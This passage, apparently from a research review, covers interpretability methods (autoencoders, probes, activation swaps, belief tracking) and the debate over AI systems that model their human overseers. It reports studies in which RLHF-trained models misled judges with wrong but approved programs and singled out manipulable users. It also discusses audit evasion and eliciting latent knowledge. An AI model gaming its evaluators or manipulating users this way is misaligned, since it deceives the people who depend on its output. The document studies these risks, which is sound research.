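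For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores, while the control scored close to chance. The trained version had a clearer advantage in smaller models. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve structure that is already in the text. Even with random weights, a network gives the word "dog" similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for it. The label "dog" then correctly predicts when the feature is active, although the network has learned nothing about dogs.

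A different measure did distinguish the trained networks from the random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of the tokens that activate each feature, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is token i's share of the feature's activation. A feature that responds only to "dog" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to "dog", "puppy", "hound" and "terrier" has 2 bits. Average entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as expected if features became more abstract, but not in the random ones. High entropy isn't enough to establish a concept, since the control had it too, so it is most useful alongside a good labelling score.

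Researchers can also randomise the autoencoder instead of the language model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary autoencoders with versions with one half kept frozen at random values. When probes could use five features at once, the frozen versions did only 3–8% worse. A successful probe built from autoencoder features is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has found the network's own units.

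### Different features each time

If autoencoders find a network's own units, two autoencoders trained on the same network should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with its best match in the other, and counted the pair as shared if the directions that detect the feature and the directions that write it back both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, where the autoencoder had about 131,000 features.

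Some of the features that did not recur were interpretable. One run on the Pythia model found a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature matched to it in the other run responded to single characters inside longer words. Even with nine runs, about 35% of a run's features appeared in none of the others. Agreement between runs was lower with larger autoencoders, and higher with longer training or an older type of autoencoder.

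Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more reassuring result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of other runs on average, though most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. This figure isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because they used a different model and a stricter matching rule.

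Removing unstable features changed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. They chose this ratio because unstable features are active less often. Automatic descriptions of unstable features also tended to be more superficial. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of descriptions of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively.

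Gerasimov and colleagues also found that although individual unstable features differed between runs, together they covered much the same part of the activation space. Similarly, the same rectangles can be described by their height and width or by the sum and difference of those lengths. A researcher could therefore reliably locate the region without knowing which directions within it, if any, the network uses as units.

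Pooling features from several training runs helps reduce the effect of the random seed. Gerasimov and colleagues removed near-duplicates from the pooled features, built a new autoencoder from those most likely to reappear across runs, and trained it briefly. It reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder. But a feature can also recur because every run has the same bias, such as one toward sparse solutions. Stability is therefore good evidence that a feature isn't an accident of the seed, but not that it is free of such bias.

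### An intervention can create its own pathway

Unlike looking for features, swapping activations shows a real effect on the system, but that effect may come through a pathway the system does not normally use.

Suppose two of the driving system's activations are a and b. Activation a is 1 when there is a pedestrian and 0 otherwise, but later layers ignore it. Activation b is always 0 in ordinary traffic, but the car would brake if b rose above 0.3. The car normally detects pedestrians through a different part of the network.

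A researcher uses a probe to find that the direction (1, 1) separates scenes with pedestrians from scenes without them. She takes the component along this direction from a scene with a pedestrian, where (a, b) = (1, 0), and copies it into a scene with an empty road, where (a, b) = (0, 0). The activations become (0.5, 0.5) and the car brakes. The direction passes both the probe and the swap test, yet the system uses neither activation to detect pedestrians. It passes because a carries information about pedestrians and raising b makes the car brake.

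In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and co-authors described what they called an interpretability illusion. According to Méloux and colleagues, their concern was that interventions can activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Zhengxuan Wu and co-authors replied in 2024, arguing among other things that explanations from their method still let people predict and manipulate the model. Méloux and colleagues think that being clear about an explanation's purpose resolves the dispute.

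The reply is convincing if the purpose is control. A developer who needs an emergency brake can use the direction (1, 1), whatever the system normally does. But the reply doesn't show that the direction represents "pedestrian", because that is a claim about how the system works when nobody intervenes.

A researcher can expose an unused pathway in several ways. In the example, swapping a alone would have no effect, and neither would swapping b alone, since b is 0 in both scenes. The researcher could also notice that b never reaches 0.5 in normal use. Or she could reverse the swap, from the empty road into the scene with a pedestrian, and the car would still brake because its usual pathway would be intact.

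The reverse swap tests whether the state is necessary, while the original swap tests only whether changing it is sufficient to affect the output. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) recommend testing both, but note that a successful result wouldn't show that a mechanism is the only one. They add that even a direction that reliably makes a model more polite may mix several concepts.

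### Fluent names for uncertain patterns

Once a state has passed a few tests, someone has to describe the result, and the description can easily claim more than the tests showed. Joshi and colleagues sort claims by a three-level scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. Association: activations in this layer predict whether the car brakes.
2. Intervention: changing the activations changes how often the car brakes.
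3. Counterfactual: in this particular scene, the car would not have braked if this state had been different.

Evidence for one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. Papers often described probing results with verbs that suggest a causal role. The count probably overstates how many researchers were wrong, because the study assigned levels to common verbs such as "encodes", which many authors may use loosely. Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to a young field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings. Still, a reader who learns that a layer "encodes pedestrians" could easily assume much more than a probe can show.

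Joshi and colleagues also argue that what we can identify in a system depends on how we can interact with it. They compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. We can't tell them apart by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up, but we can with a magnet. Similarly, if all of a developer's scenes show pedestrians near zebra crossings, she can't interact with the system in a way that separates the two. Any name she chooses for what the system represents will go beyond her evidence, and "pedestrian" will seem natural mainly because she already has that concept.

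People have made this mistake with simpler methods such as topic models, which group words that tend to occur together. Joshi and colleagues cite research in which labels made arbitrary clusters seem meaningful. Language models may make the problem worse, because they can produce a fluent name for almost any list of examples, including those drawn from the features of random networks.

Automatic names can still contain real information about features. Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the descriptions of features, and it predicted with 88% accuracy which features were stable. This doesn't show that each name was right.

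### People disagree about their own concepts

These tests require a definite human concept for the system to match. The concept of a pedestrian is nearly definite, but many others are less settled.

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studied how well one language model can convey a concept to another. The study used 1,270 concepts for judging texts in eight areas, including humour, peer review and creative writing. One model labelled texts according to a concept, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model saw the labelled texts and wrote a rule that would produce the labels. The first model then applied this rule to new texts, and the researchers compared the results with its original labelling.

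They repeated this with pairs drawn from 14 models to see how the results changed with capability. For 321 concepts, the models already did about as well as on simple rules such as "contains a question mark". For 884, they were still improving. For the other 65, they had levelled off at a lower score. These concepts, such as a community's in-jokes, often depended on social groups and identity.

Spangher and colleagues then looked for published studies of how well people agree about the same concepts. These studies often report a coefficient such as κ = (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is how often two people agree and c is how often they would agree by chance. If two people agree on 90% of texts and would agree on 80% by chance, κ is 0.5. Spangher and colleagues counted anything below 0.4 as poor agreement.

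| Concepts | With a study of human agreement | Moderate or high agreement | Poor agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 that the models failed to convey | 37 | 76% | 24% |
| 1,205 others | 679 | 47% | 53% |

People often agree about concepts that these models can't convey to each other, such as the target of a dark-humour meme (κ = 0.72). But people agreed poorly on more than half of the other concepts with a relevant study. Their agreement was only 0.12 on how funny something is and 0.21 on whether a text is balanced and free from bias, although the language models conveyed both concepts well or were getting better at it. Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that they share a human concept, because they may agree on something more definite than anything people share.

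These percentages are rough because a language-model agent searched for the studies, and a language model chose the closest match when there were several. The concepts also came from creative and qualitative fields, where we expect more disagreement than about pedestrians or traffic lights. And people who disagree about individual cases may still share a concept, just as two friends can mean the same thing by "funny" but laugh at different jokes.

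Human disagreement also limits how precisely we can test a system. If two people typically agree on 75% of cases, a system that agrees with a person on 75% of them is doing as well as another person would. A score of 90% against the majority's labels might mean that the system understands the concept unusually well, or that it has learned the habits of a particular group of annotators. Recording how people's answers are distributed gives more information than recording a single "correct" label. But if people don't share a concept, adding annotators will measure the disagreement more accurately without resolving it.

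### Failing to find a concept

A developer may want to show that a concept is absent, for instance that a system has no state for "nobody is watching". Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that researchers could list all of a model's features and so check that it will never lie. Their results count against this, because a single autoencoder run misses interpretable features that another run finds.

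A concept can also be present in a form that the chosen method can't detect. Suppose two activations are each 0 or 1, and the concept applies when exactly one of them is 1. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. If the combinations are equally common, the difference in means is zero, because both activations average 0.5 whether or not the concept applies. A more flexible probe would find the concept, but it might also construct a concept from information that the system never combines.

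The test data may also never activate the state. If a state stays inactive in 3,000 randomly chosen scenes, the developer can be 95% confident only that it is active in at most about 0.1% of such scenes. That estimate applies only to scenes of the same kind. A state that responds to a situation nobody has thought of could stay inactive however many ordinary scenes the developer tries.

A negative result is more informative if we know how often the method finds concepts that are there. Spangher and colleagues used simple planted rules to estimate the best result their method could achieve. A developer could also train networks known to use a certain concept and measure how often her search finds it. Suppose she starts out thinking the concept is equally likely to be present or absent, and her search gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the concept is absent. If the search finds 95% of planted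 concepts, a negative result reduces the probability that the concept is present to 5%. If it finds only 60%, the probability is still about 30%. These probabilities may be too low, because planted concepts could be easier to find than ones a network develops by itself.

### Which problems could better data or methods remove?

Better data or methods can help when rival accounts of a system predict different results in a test we could run. Such tests include checking untrained copies, repeating runs, trying unfamiliar inputs and doing reverse swaps. They should remove most errors caused by random structure, unlucky seeds, overfitted maps and unused pathways.

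More varied data can also separate concepts that usually occur together. Joshi and colleagues describe a type of autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts differing in one or more concepts. If the pairs are varied enough and certain assumptions hold, it provably recovers the concepts that change, apart from their order and scale. But if a text's sentiment changes only when its topic does, the method can't separate the two. This limit remains unless someone can write or collect texts in which one changes without the other.

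No test can distinguish between two accounts of a circuit that are recodings of each other, such as the two that Geiger and colleagues give for four switches. No finite search can cover every way of storing a concept or every situation in which it might matter. And when people don't share a concept, the system has nothing definite to match.

The remaining uncertainty matters more for some uses than for others. Joshi and colleagues suggest that classification needs only a representation in which a linear probe can still separate the cases. Steering may need only the right group of directions, even if nobody can tell the individual directions apart. Editing a single fact requires identifying an individual element. The reproducible regions that Gerasimov and colleagues found might therefore be enough to steer a model towards or away from a subject, but not to edit one fact about it without changing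 others.

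## Must a system that people can follow contain a model of people?

A system that people can follow need not contain a model of people. System A, which multiplies a rectangle's height by its width, is easy to follow, but no part of it predicts what people think, want, approve of or do.

Systems that learn are a harder case. Developers often make them understandable by having people judge how they work, and the judgments contain information about those people. Some alignment researchers think a system would be safer without that information.

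### The argument from independent audits

In an online essay in early 2019, Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that safety researchers should put more effort into systems without models of humans. They imagine a very capable AI system that designs the mass transit for a new city. Its developers first test it on data from invented cities, some of them outlandish. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and supporting arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant ask whether the developers should then build what it designs for the real city.

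Kumar and Garrabrant think the answer depends on whether the system models people. They distinguish what people would want on reflection from the procedures used to approximate it, such as asking planners with limited time whether a design looks good. A system that models transit but not planners can produce a design that looks good mainly by producing a good one. A system that also models what planners approve can exploit whatever they tend to overlook.

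Suppose 20% of candidate designs are good, and planners approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 100 designs, they approve 18 good ones and 8 bad ones, so an approved design has a 69% chance of being good. If the system contains a model of what the planners overlook, so that they approve 60% of its bad designs, the chance falls to 27%, even though the planners are just as careful. Adding planners may not help. Three who each catch 60% of bad designs would together catch 94% if their mistakes were independent, but only 60% if they all missed the same ones.

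Kumar and Garrabrant compare auditing an AI system to giving a student an exam. A high score is good evidence that she knows the material if she studied the material, and weaker evidence if she studied past papers. They concede that avoiding human models doesn't make an audit fully independent. Developers who reject a flawed design, debug the system and try again also select for designs that get past them. But this selection pressure is weaker than the pressure inside a system that aims at approval, because it acts much less often.

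They also worry about bugs, since a system that knows what people care about can do more harm if its goal is wrong. OpenAI once accidentally reversed the reward while training a language model on human ratings. The same bug caused a second reversal that kept the text fluent. The instructions told raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text.

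### What happens when training rewards approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested something close to the audit argument with human judges. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, usually with an automated substitute for the human raters. In one experiment, the model wrote programs. Judges in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests from a longer set.

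Judges approved the programs more often after training, but the programs were hardly any more likely to be correct. The share of wrong programs that judges accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. On questions about long passages, where the reward came from a model of human judgments, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often when their output was wrong. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a simulated marketplace, where RLHF increased both evaluators' satisfaction and the use of empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language.

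The training also made the wrong programs harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and a more complicated structure, so judges relied on their own tests instead of following the logic. Rewarding a system when people approve of its results can evidently make the work behind those results harder to follow.

These results support Kumar and Garrabrant, but they also suggest that an audit can lose its independence even when the system contains no model of people. A program-writing model can pass simple tests by handling simple inputs correctly, without representing a judge. The reward already contained information about how people check programs, and that may have been enough to produce this behavior.

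### Feedback on results and feedback on steps

*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) transcribes a conversation in which Garrabrant returned to the subject with Rohin Shah, who had by then joined DeepMind. Shah's main claim was that how much a system models people depends mostly on its task, and much less on where its feedback comes from. A marketing system has to know a lot about people, but a physics system needs to know very little, even if people train it.

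Garrabrant replied that in some training methods, people oversee the reasoning as well as the answer. In iterated amplification, for example, a person with AI helpers breaks a hard question into easier ones, and a new model learns from how they answer the original question. The oversight can carry information about the person even when the question is about physics.

Shah accepted this and restated it as a difference between feedback on results, which can be nearly independent of people, and feedback on process. If there is no correct, human-independent standard for judging a process, the judgments will contain information about people that the system can pick up. He guessed that process-level feedback might increase the information about people tenfold in a physics system, a number he said he had made up, and by about 1% in a marketing system.

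Feedback on results can still involve people, however. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) defines process supervision as a reward for each step and outcome supervision as a single total reward for the whole attempt. By that definition, ordinary RLHF counts as outcome supervision, because people compare complete answers. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) notes that either a human expert or a formal verifier can judge individual steps.

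| Source of the judgment | Feedback on the result | Feedback on each step |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Compares the final answer with a known one | Checks each inference in a formal proof |
| Person | Chooses the better of two complete answers | Approves or rejects each action |

Shah's point therefore holds when people judge the steps. A formal verifier can reward sound reasoning without giving the system much information about people, but a proof it accepts may be far too long for anyone to follow.

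Models can gain some skill at judging steps from feedback on results. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models trained to judge whether whole solutions were right generally got better at judging individual steps too. Late in training, one model got worse at judging steps, perhaps because it had learned a shortcut to the final verdict. A model that was already better at checking steps did not get worse, and that ability may have come partly from human writing.

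Garrabrant thought iterated amplification should work about as well on physics problems if well-intentioned aliens replaced the people. If so, the method doesn't depend on anything specific to humans. But the aliens would presumably approve steps that they could follow themselves, and people might find the resulting system opaque. To make a system legible to people, the feedback has to reflect what people can follow.

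There are still good reasons to want such feedback, since without it, as Shah put it, a system's process could be wild. *MONA* (2025) describes a method that rewards each step partly according to the overseer's estimate of how much it will help later, and trains the system to pursue only the immediate reward. The system then gains nothing from a long plan that the overseer can't understand. It can still gain from a single step that merely looks useful, which *MONA* treats as the easier problem.

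Garrabrant was more worried about distinguishing systems that model people to help them from systems that model people to manipulate them. He saw no hope of doing this, which was his main reason for wanting to keep systems from thinking about people at all. He did think that after twenty years of serious effort, researchers might be able to tell whether a superintelligent system was thinking about physics or about people.

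Shah was more optimistic about oversight. He also doubted that a system's ignorance of people would protect anyone for long. A physics system with goals of its own might want more resources, learn about the outside world to get them, and quickly come to understand people. He thought the physics approach was less risky than amplification for systems somewhat smarter than people, but much more frightening for far smarter ones.

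### How a system becomes legible

How much information about people a legible system must contain depends on how it became legible. If people design it by hand, only the designers need to know how people think. System A's designers chose height and width because people think of rectangles that way, so its parts are familiar even though no state in the system predicts what people will find familiar.

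A system can also be legible because its task is simple. The network that learned to add modulo 113 was trained only on numbers and correct answers, with no information about who would read it, and people who know trigonometry can follow what it does. Garrabrant and Shah mention more capable systems that need little or no knowledge of people, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and programs that learn Go by playing themselves. But these are much harder to follow than the small network, and developers can't count on a system trained for a demanding task to be readable.

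The remaining option is to train for legibility with human ratings. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) did this in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*. Their algorithm searches for accurate models that people find interpretable, and is designed to need as few user studies as possible. The simple measure of interpretability that best matched people's preferences seemed to differ between data sets. The ratings therefore gave the algorithm information that a fixed rule, such as "use fewer operations", would not have provided.

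If people choose the most readable of 1,024 candidate models, their choice adds at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information. That may be enough to pick out a readable decision tree, but the tree won't contain a model of the people who picked it. A million yes-or-no ratings of whether people can follow a system could convey up to a million bits. If what people can follow varies with their background and the subject, a system that receives that many ratings could become easier to follow by learning to predict them.

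*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a case between these extremes. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model called R1-Zero with automatic rewards for correct answers and for using the right format. It reasoned well, but its written reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek began training the next model, R1, on thousands of examples of conversational, "human-aligned" reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), human annotators made some of these examples by correcting R1-Zero's own reasoning. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance but made the text more readable, according to the company's report as quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

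In this example, the model's writing did not become readable just because the model became more capable, and DeepSeek had to add information about readers. The language reward added very little, mainly that people prefer to read one language at a time. The example also covers only the text the models write, which may differ from the computation behind it. And R1-Zero started from a model trained on text in several languages, so it already contained information about people.

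Ratings also teach a system about raters' quirks. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often give ratings without holding a real opinion, or form one on the spot from context. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. Ratings of a system's reasoning probably have similar problems. A system trained on them might learn both which explanations people can follow and which ones tired raters accept.

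### Mutual information with reviewers

Garrabrant's intuition about detecting human models starts from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose two types of reviewer are equally common, one preferring short explanations and the other long ones. Before a review, the uncertainty about the reviewer's type T is H(T) = 1 bit. Inside the system, an internal bit B matches the reviewer's type 90% of the time. Once we know B, the remaining uncertainty is

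H(T | B) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The mutual information is the difference, I(T; B) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

This doesn't show that the system models its reviewers. Perhaps those who like short explanations mostly work in the evening, and B records the time of day. The calculation would give 0.53 bits either way. A researcher could change B and see whether the explanations get shorter. They could also ask some evening reviewers to work in the morning, to see whether B follows the reviewer's preference or the time of day.

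A low score isn't reassuring either. If every reviewer falls for the same trick, they are all of one type, so the mutual information is zero even if the system has a detailed account of why the trick works. The score can also be small when the information is dangerous. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users would reward manipulative answers, the models learned to identify those users from contextual cues and behaved properly with the rest. An internal bit that identified the 2% perfectly would share only 0.14 bits of information with the user's type, about a quarter of the figure for the reviewers.

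Those models' behaviour is better evidence than any correlation, because it shows that they used information about the user. They may still have relied on something simple, such as a link between signs of dependence and encouraging replies. Their model of people would then be very narrow, with little or no account of what the users believed.

Garrabrant warned that mutual information was not the right metric, though the intuition behind it was similar. It is intractable to compute for a large system, and it depends on the assumed distribution of people and situations. A participant in the discussion suggested measuring only the information that remains after accounting for physics and other background facts. Garrabrant thought the right concept might be a kind of "logical mutual information" that nobody had yet defined.

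He compared the goal to removing information about race from a system that assigns credit scores. Developers can train a second network to predict applicants' race from the system's last layer, and train the system so that this prediction fails. He wanted something like this for thoughts about people, only much better. Like a probe, though, the second network can miss information that is still there.

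### Can a useful system avoid modelling people?

A system with no knowledge of people may not be much use to them. One commenter on the 2019 essay said that each bit of information about what people want halves the range of things a system might do. A useful system needs many such bits, and a system that can interpret them all has a fairly good model of people. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged that it isn't obvious how to get from a superb theorem prover to a good future. In 2021, Garrabrant suggested that a system confined to science might help invent brain scanning. Shah thought amplification was more than a hundred times as likely to work. Garrabrant claimed only that his approach deserved more attention than it got, not that it would probably succeed.

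It is also difficult to keep information about people out of a task completely. A transit system is for passengers, so its designer has to know when they travel and how far they will walk. Even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever set it. Another commenter argued that nearly every practical way of describing the world is implicitly human, with quantum field theory as a possible exception. Measures of a system's side effects, for instance, usually ignore differences that people don't care about. The commenter added that developers who push hard to reduce human modelling might end up with less of it overall, but that most of what remains might be hard to find.

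These points count against a system with no information about people, but the audit argument doesn't require one. The transit system can have information about how far passengers will walk, as long as it has none about what impresses planners. That requirement is much weaker, although a very capable system might be able to infer what impresses planners from its general information about people.

For today's leading systems, the greater obstacle is that they learn from human text. Kumar and Garrabrant noted that a system trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human writing and video. A language model has learned a great deal about what people say and approve of before anyone rates its reasoning. Even a small amount of feedback could then teach it to apply that knowledge to its overseers. Finding out how accurately it models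 them would require separate tests.

Developers of such systems can still keep the audit out of training. In the programming experiment, the complete set of tests, 34 per problem on average, exposed wrong programs that had satisfied the judges. Another commenter on the 2019 essay proposed training a system on deliberately distorted approval and checking whether it still avoids what people actually disapprove of. But the audit also has to differ in kind from the training. The judges' own tests were not part of the training either, and wrong programs often passed them because people tend to think of the same simple tests.

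## How could one check that a system's picture of human understanding is accurate?

Suppose a driving system brakes for a pedestrian and explains why to its passenger, and a state inside the system indicates that the passenger has understood. Checking this picture takes two separate investigations. An interpretability researcher has to show that the state represents the passenger's understanding, because it might only register that the explanation was correct. Somebody also has to find out from the passenger whether she understood, because the system might be wrong about her.

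### A probe that reads the truth instead of the belief

People are right about most ordinary things, so what someone believes usually matches what is true. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on 100 short stories, each followed by a statement, to predict whether the main character believes the statement. In 95 of the stories, the character believes the statement exactly when it is true. A probe that detects only whether the statement is true scores 95%, but it gets all five of the other stories wrong. A probe that detects the character's belief, but is wrong 10% of the time whether or not belief and truth differ, scores about 90%. A researcher who compared only the total scores would therefore choose the probe that doesn't detect belief.

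More generally, if belief and truth match in a fraction m of cases, a probe that reads the truth scores m, and one that reads the opposite of the truth scores 1 − m. Testing only on false beliefs would rule out the first probe but give the second a score of 100%. At m = 0.5, both probes do no better than guessing.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used stories with this property, adapted from tests that psychologists give to children. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other, and each version comes with two statements:

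| | "The pitcher contains almond milk" (true) | "The pitcher contains oat milk" (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | She believes it | She doesn't believe it |
| Noor doesn't see the swap | She doesn't believe it | She believes it |

Noor believes the statement in exactly one cell of each row and column, so neither the truth of the statement nor whether she saw the swap predicts her belief by itself. A linear probe that could read only these two facts, each along its own direction, would get at most three of the four cells right, or 75%.

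Zhu and his co-authors trained probes on every attention head of the language model Mistral-7B. Probes on many heads could detect whether the statement was true. On most heads, the probe for Noor's belief did no better than guessing, but on a group in the middle layers its accuracy exceeded 80%. These heads seem to combine the two facts into something like a belief, though chance may have raised their scores a little because they were the best of about a thousand.

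The researchers then pushed the activations of the best heads towards "the character believes it and it is false". Mistral's accuracy on false-belief stories rose from 33% to 66%, while its accuracy on true-belief stories fell from 95% to 85%. Random directions had almost no effect. Contradicting the truth more often would also raise the first score and lower the second, so the share of stories where Mistral got both versions right is more informative. That share rose from 31% to 58%, which suggests that Mistral was tracking the character's beliefs better.

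The same experiment gave much less convincing results on another model, DeepSeek-7B. Its false-belief accuracy rose from 47% to 74% and its true-belief accuracy fell from 73% to 63%, but it got both versions right in only 38% of stories, compared with 37% before. That is almost the lowest figure possible given those two accuracies, since 74 + 63 − 100 = 37. The intervention seems mainly to have changed which version of a story the model got right.

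### How models keep a character's belief apart from reality

Later studies examined how models compute a character's belief. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied stories in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a mug with coffee. Asked what Carla believes the mug contains, the model works as follows:

1. It marks each character, object and drink as coming first or second in the story.
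2. At the question, it uses the marks for Carla and the mug to find the mark of the matching drink, "second".
3. It uses that mark to look back at the drink itself and retrieves "coffee".

To test this account, the researchers ran a second story with different drinks, in which the correct answer was the drink mentioned first, "tea". They took the model's state just before its answer to the second story and copied it into the same position in the first. When they did this in layers 34 to 52 of a 70-billion-parameter model, the output was "beer", which was the wrong answer to both questions but was the first drink in the original story, as the account predicts. If the copied state had already contained the answer, the output would have been "tea", as it was when they copied the state from deeper layers.

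This is strong evidence for the mechanism, though each experiment used only 80 stories, all of which the model had answered correctly. The simplest stories can also be answered by tracking who filled what, without a concept of belief. When the text added that Bob could see what Carla was doing, the model created another mark for this and used it to add her actions to Bob's beliefs.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used texts in which a person's belief conflicts with reality, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." In models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, they found a "value slot" that holds a colour and a "router" at the end of the question that determines whether the model answers with the believed colour or the real one.

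The slot doesn't record whether the colour it holds is the believed one or the real one. Swapping the part of the activations that controlled answers about belief changed answers about reality 87–95% as effectively. The researchers also copied the router from a text about someone's belief, involving a different object and colour, into a question that the model would normally answer with the real colour. Every time, the model switched to the believed colour of the cup in the question, rather than the other object's colour. Removing the belief router from one model reduced its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, while removing random directions made almost no difference.

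A probe alone would have been misleading. At the colour word, a linear probe classified with perfect accuracy whether the text presented the colour as a belief or as reality, but the slot at that position did not select between the two. Steele and colleagues also show that a test needs two colours, because with only one a model could succeed by copying it. On questions about what one character thinks another believes, a three-billion-parameter model was right 94% of the time when the text mentioned one colour and only 28% when it mentioned two.

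Other recent work also gives good reasons to think that language models can represent a belief separately from the facts. *Mechanist* (2026) describes an AI system for interpretability research. The system found attention heads with separate roles for personal and attributed beliefs, and confirmed those roles by ablation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports evidence that belief representations become more reliable with model size and with training to follow instructions. But all the characters in this work are fictional, and the text determines what they believe.

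### Reading what a model assumes about its user

A real user's beliefs and characteristics are not written into the conversation. In 2024, Yida Chen and co-authors built TalkTuner, a dashboard that shows users how a language model internally represents their demographic attributes and lets them change that representation. According to *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026), the dashboard improved transparency and users' experience. We can't tell from either result whether the dashboard showed the assumptions the model was using.

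Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, distinguish what a model assumes about a user from what is true of the user. They add to the conversation a question whose answer depends on the assumption, such as where to renew a driving licence. If the model names an office in Tokyo, it has assumed that the user lives in Japan. A second language model reads several such answers and classifies the assumption, which the researchers call the first model's "revealed belief".

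They then used the method of *LatentQA* (2024) to train a decoder to read the assumption directly from the activations. In this method, a copy of the language model receives the activations and answers questions about them in ordinary words. It beat linear probes by 32 percentage points on an earlier task. Because the decoder is so flexible, it needs the same checks as any complex probe.

In real conversations, the decoder's answer about users' gender matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, which measures how well the decoder reads the model. It matched the users' own survey answers 61% of the time, which measures how well that reading fits the users. When asked directly, the model gave answers that matched the survey only 56% of the time. A probe trained on users' real gender would confuse reading the model with predicting gender, because it would learn any clue to gender in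 the activations, including clues that the model didn't use. Choi and colleagues found that their decoder matched the revealed belief better than such a probe.

These figures cover only one attribute, gender, in one model, because most follow-up questions biased the result. For example, when asked to write a story about the user, the model almost always wrote about a woman. One middle layer was often enough to read the model's assumption, but steering it reliably required a decoder with access to all layers. Gender is also very different from understanding. A similar test of whether a model thinks a user has understood an explanation would need follow-up questions that the model answers differently for people who have and haven't understood it.

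Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, came somewhat closer by studying what a model assumes the user wants. They asked language models to score messages on nine dimensions, including whether the user was seeking emotional support and whether the user was right. They then trained linear probes to predict these scores from the model's activations, and added the probes' directions to the activations while the model answered. Strengthening assumptions such as "seeking validation" generally made the answers more validating, and strengthening "seeking information" made them less validating.

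One label fitted badly, because strengthening the assumption that the user wanted objectivity made answers vaguer and more hedged, when the researchers had expected more direct ones. Many of the probes also used one model's activations to predict another model's scores. This shows that the activations contain enough information to predict an assumption, but not that the first model makes it. Cheng and colleagues warn that their results don't establish a unique internal state for each assumption, and that the directions may capture language features that accompany the assumption.

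### Eliciting latent knowledge

A researcher who looks for a system's representation of what a person believes may instead find its representation of what is true. Eliciting Latent Knowledge, a problem that Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out in 2021, concerns the opposite mistake, in which developers try to learn what a system knows but instead learn what a person would conclude. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the problem as a contrast between a "direct translator", which reports what the system internally represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a person would infer from limited evidence.

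Suppose a driving system has cameras and radar. Its developers train a reporter, an extra component that reads the system's activations and answers "Was there a pedestrian?" The training answers come from people who watched the camera footage. In 20 of 1,000 clips, fog hid a pedestrian whom the radar detected, and people answered "no". A perfect direct translator agrees with 980 of the answers, and a perfect human simulator agrees with all 1,000, so training favours the simulator. If the developers discard those 20 clips, the two reporters tie, and the data don't determine which one training will produce.

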